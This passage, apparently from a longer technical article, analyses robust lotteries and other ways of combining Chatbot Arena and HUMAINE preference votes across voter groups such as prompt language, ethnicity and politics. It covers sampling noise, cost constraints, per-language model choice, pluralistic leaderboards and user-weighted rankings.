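Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to the four prompt languages and 23 models described earlier. At ρ = 0, the lottery sends every request to Gemini 2.5 Pro. At ρ = 1, it sends 36.3% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% to DeepSeek R1, 27.4% to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% to Claude Opus 4. The frontier set therefore grows from one model to four. The models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show which models are best today.

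These are the win rates against the strongest opponent in each language, on the votes used to choose the mix:

| Prompt language | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Four-model mix | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.7% | 45.2% | −3.5 |
| Polish | 47.8% | 43.9% | −3.9 |
| Chinese | 33.3% | 43.9% | +10.6 |
| Russian | 28.6% | 43.9% | +15.3 |

Russian and Chinese gain much more than English and Polish lose, but account for only about a sixth of the votes, so the vote-weighted average falls by 0.8 points.

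The mix also depends on which votes happen to be in the data. To test this, Khalaf and colleagues resampled the votes 200 times and recalculated the lottery each time. In these runs, a higher ρ tended to move requests towards OpenAI's o3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The published mix excludes o3 but includes Opus 4, which isn't among the seven models in their chart of the resampled lotteries. They write that robust lotteries "recover a stable set of top performing models", but these results suggest that only some of the set is stable.

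Another of their theorems is relevant when developers privately test many versions of one model on Arena. If a developer adds versions that do no better than an existing model against any opponent in any group, the other models keep their shares of the lottery. But the theorem assumes the true margins are known. With 10 or 20 votes per pair, an equally good version will often look better against some opponents by luck, so a developer could still gain by submitting many versions.

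### The cost-performance frontier

To find the cost-performance frontier, Khalaf and colleagues add one more constraint to the linear program:

Σ_i p_i c_i ≤ B

Here c_i is model i's price per million input tokens and B is the budget. Solving the program at many budgets gives the curve. The robust lottery's win rate in the worst-off language is well above the maximal lottery's across the range of budgets.

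At the prices they list, Gemini 2.5 Pro costs $1.25 per million input tokens and the four-model mix averages $1.60. Opus 4 is responsible for most of that:

| Model | Share of requests | Price per million input tokens | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.3% | $1.25 | $0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29.7% | $0.28 | $0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 27.4% | $0.24 | $0.07 |
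| Opus 4 | 6.7% | $15.00 | $1.00 |

Opus 4 answers one request in 15 but accounts for 62% of the cost. A buyer who could accept a slightly lower guarantee would probably drop it first. The calculation leaves out output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 produce a lot of them, so the real curve could look quite different.

### Results on votes held back from the choice

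Khalaf and colleagues also chose lotteries using 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%, because a lottery will look good on the votes used to choose it. On these held-out votes, a higher ρ raised the win rate in the worst-off languages and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. They plot the rates but don't list them. All are between about 30% and 44%, so the gain for the worst-off language was at most about 14 points.

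The overall win rate was higher on the votes used to choose the lottery than on the held-out votes, but this gap also shrank, from about 6 points at ρ = 0 to about 2 points at ρ = 1. The robust lottery's performance is therefore easier to predict, which is useful to a buyer even if the languages don't really differ.

Mixing can produce both results even if languages don't differ. If a model's measured win rate against one opponent is too low by chance, a mix that gives the model a third of requests includes only a third of that error. With the shares in the published mix, sampling error against a given opponent is about 55% of a single model's.

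This matters because the score is the lowest of many noisy results. Suppose all 23 models were equally good in Russian, and a new sample had 14 votes per pair, the average in the original data. A single model's lowest measured win rate against its 22 opponents would be about 25%, and the four-model mix's would be about 36%. The mix would appear 11 points better for Russian-language voters, although both have a true win rate of 50%. If the test uses the held-out votes to pick the worst opponent, the effect is probably larger, because those votes include fewer than three per pair in Russian.

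Applying the shuffling test described earlier to the lotteries would show how much of the gain comes from mixing alone. A simpler check is to compare the robust lottery with an equal mix of the four highest-ranked models.

### How a few votes can determine the mix

At ρ = 1, a language's number of votes no longer affects its influence, so chance results in a language with few votes can decide the overall result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rates show how few votes are involved. Its 28.57% in Russian is exactly two-sevenths, which is what 4 wins in 14 votes would give. If Gemini's true win rate in Russian were 55% against every opponent, the lowest of its 22 measured rates would still be about 30% on average, so its apparent weakness in Russian is about what sampling error would produce.

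The English figure, 48.70%, equals 56 wins in 115. It almost certainly comes from Gemini's pairing with o4 Mini, which has 115 English votes and which o4 Mini won. If two of those voters had chosen Gemini instead, one of the five largest reversals in the study would not have occurred.

Small changes in the 26,172 English votes would not change the shares of the four models in the mix, because the mix wins at least 45.2% in English, more than the 43.9% it can guarantee elsewhere. The shares depend on the results in which the mix wins only 43.9%. A mix of four models normally has four such results, each involving up to four pairs of models. At the average number of votes per pair, that is about 230 votes out of 37,109.

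A robust lottery fitted to noisy votes can do worse for every group. Suppose Spanish-language voters in the three-model example actually agree with English-language voters, and model 3 beat model 1 only by chance. Model 1 alone would then win at least half of its comparisons in both languages, while the robust lottery would win only 40% of its comparisons against model 1 in both.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a rule for setting ρ from the amount of data:

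ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) ln(2/δ))

Here K is the number of groups, n is the number of votes and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With the four languages and δ = 5%, ρ is about 0.025, far below the ρ = 1 that produced the four-model mix. But the rule protects only against errors in the languages' shares of the votes. It assumes the margins within each language are known, though they are much less certain than the shares.

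A buyer could reduce the noise before calculating the lottery by pulling each language's win rates towards the pooled ones, as described earlier for rankings. Khalaf and colleagues add a small constant to every count, which does a little of this but has little effect on a pair with 14 votes. Excluding small languages would also reduce the noise, but it would leave their speakers unprotected.

### Ethnicity and politics in HUMAINE

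Khalaf and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 models from HUMAINE, grouping voters by ethnicity and, separately, by politics. They didn't group voters by age, which would be the obvious next step because the data include age and HUMAINE's rankings vary most with it.

A higher ρ again helped the worst-off groups on held-out votes. The plotted rates range from about 30% to 47% for ethnic groups and from 38% to 46% for political groups. On the votes used to choose the lotteries, the lowest rate is about 20% for ethnic groups and 38% for political groups.

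Group size is a likely reason for that difference. The smallest ethnic group, "Mixed", has 1,392 votes, or 13 per pair of models, while the smallest political group has 2,826, or 27 per pair. The HUMAINE study found similar differences in ranking for both traits, so if disagreement were the main cause, political groups should do about as badly as ethnic ones.

They report similar results for Search Arena, with votes grouped by language or by the purpose of the prompt. These results are harder to interpret because the counts for four languages add up to 17,240 votes, while the release has only 12,652. The analysis may include conversations in which nobody voted.

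### Choosing models separately for each language

A multilingual service may not need to compromise on a single mix, because it can detect the language of each prompt and choose a model accordingly. In the three-model example, it could use model 1 for English and an equal mix of all three for Spanish. That guarantees 50% in both languages, compared with 40% for the robust lottery.

Khalaf and colleagues calculate a separate maximal lottery for each language in the Arena votes:

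| Prompt language | Votes | Models in the lottery | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, o4 Mini 20% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 1 | o3 100% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 7 | DeepSeek R1 31%, Opus 4 (thinking) 20% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) 27% |

Each lottery guarantees 50% on the votes used to choose it, 6 points more than the four-model mix guarantees in Polish, Russian and Chinese. The lotteries differ greatly between languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 75% of English requests but only 3% of Russian ones.

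Noise could explain much of this too. A lottery includes several models only if some results form cycles, and random results often form cycles. If every result between 23 models were a coin toss, the maximal lottery would contain between 11 and 12 of them on average. The Russian lottery contains seven, which could reflect both real differences and luck.

A lottery chosen from one small language's votes would fall short of its 50% on new votes. The pooled lottery fell short by about 6 points. If the shortfall is proportional to sampling error, a lottery chosen from the Russian votes alone would fall short by about 19 points and win about 31%. With so few votes, the four-model mix might do better even for Russian speakers. A service that has more votes, or that combines each language's results with the pooled ones, should choose by language.

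The robust lottery makes more sense for groups that a service can't identify. A service usually doesn't know its users' ethnicity or politics, and many people would object to being asked so that it could choose a model for them. The lottery protects these groups without identifying anyone. But the measured differences between them are small, so the protection may not help much.

### Deciding what counts as a group

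A model's worst-group result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. In the earlier example with invented win rates, model A's lowest rate was 35%, in Chinese, and B's was 44%, in English, so B ranked higher. If the analyst merges Russian and Chinese into one group, A wins 44.8% of that group's votes. This is now A's lowest rate, so A ranks above B, although no vote has changed.

Dividing voters more finely adds constraints, so the guarantee measured on a given set of votes can only fall or stay the same. Part of the fall comes from noise. Grouping by prompt language treats all English-language voters as one group, although they may disagree among themselves.

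Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues avoid naming groups in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026). Two of them also worked on robust lotteries. They ask whether the top of a ranking offers something to every large bloc of users, whoever its members are. A list of the top k models is locally stable if no model outside it is preferred to everything on it by more than 1/k of users:

share of users who prefer a to all k models ≤ 1/k, for every model a outside the list

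In the paper's example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley-Terry ranking follows the majority, so its top three are a, b and c. But 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three, so the list isn't stable. Replacing c with f makes it stable, and the list then includes every user's favourite.

Letting people choose from a list of models can serve them better than a lottery. If someone identified the two blocs, the robust lottery would send half of all requests to a and half to f, so each user would get their favourite model half the time and their least favourite the other half.

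Haghtalab and colleagues also describe a second population with the same pairwise results, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. No method that uses only pooled votes can therefore detect whether a bloc is left out. To find out, an arena has to ask each person for several comparisons, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

Their algorithm also chooses which pairs to show each person as it goes, so it can't run on Arena's existing votes. They instead tested it on simulated users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 kinds of prompt in the 2025 release. When users in a cluster had similar tastes, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five exceeded the 1/k limit, while their own rankings stayed within it at every length. The proven guarantee is much weaker. For a list of fixed length, it limits the dissatisfied share to slightly more than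 16/k, which is above 100% for a top ten and so rules out nothing.

Moondra and colleagues go further and present their portfolios of rankings as a way to protect each individual vote. This also avoids naming groups, but a single vote is too noisy to show what a person would prefer next time.

### Leaderboards with weights set by users

A different response is to let each leaderboard reader decide which votes matter. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this for the 2025 Arena votes. They sorted the prompts into 8 broad topics, 53 narrower ones and 400 small clusters. Users pick the topics relevant to them, give more weight to the most important ones and see how the ranking changes. They can also read the prompts behind any result.

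The weights can make a large difference to how models rank. MiniMax's M1 model ranks 19th overall but first in maths, where its record of 138 wins and 30 losses is too lopsided to be luck. None of Anthropic's eight models is in the overall top 20 by win rate, but three are in the top five for data processing and analysis. About 30% of prompts concern programming and AI, so someone who needs a model for teaching history has good reason to change the weights.

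Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI models tried the interface in 45-minute sessions. Without prompting, some noticed the danger of small samples. One dismissed a model with a 100% win rate in maths education because that rate was based on few votes, and another added related topics to get more evidence. A test with ten experienced users can't show how well the public would manage. Someone who keeps adjusting the weights can also eventually find a ranking that puts their preferred model first. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases.

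The interface covers topics, but the same approach would work for languages, an extension Jung and colleagues suggest. The score would be the pooled win rate, with the reader's own weights replacing the vote shares. This suits a company that knows its customers, but it doesn't protect a minority among them. A company with the language mix in the earlier example would give Chinese a weight of 7% and choose A, which loses 65% of Chinese votes.

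A robust lottery could start from the company's weights and use ρ to set how far they might be wrong. In that example, A alone remains the best choice until about 19% of the weight can move from English to Chinese, after which the lottery begins to include B. At ρ = 1, it sends 29% of requests to A and 71% to B, and guarantees a win rate of 45.7%. Using B for Chinese prompts and A for the rest guarantees 50%.
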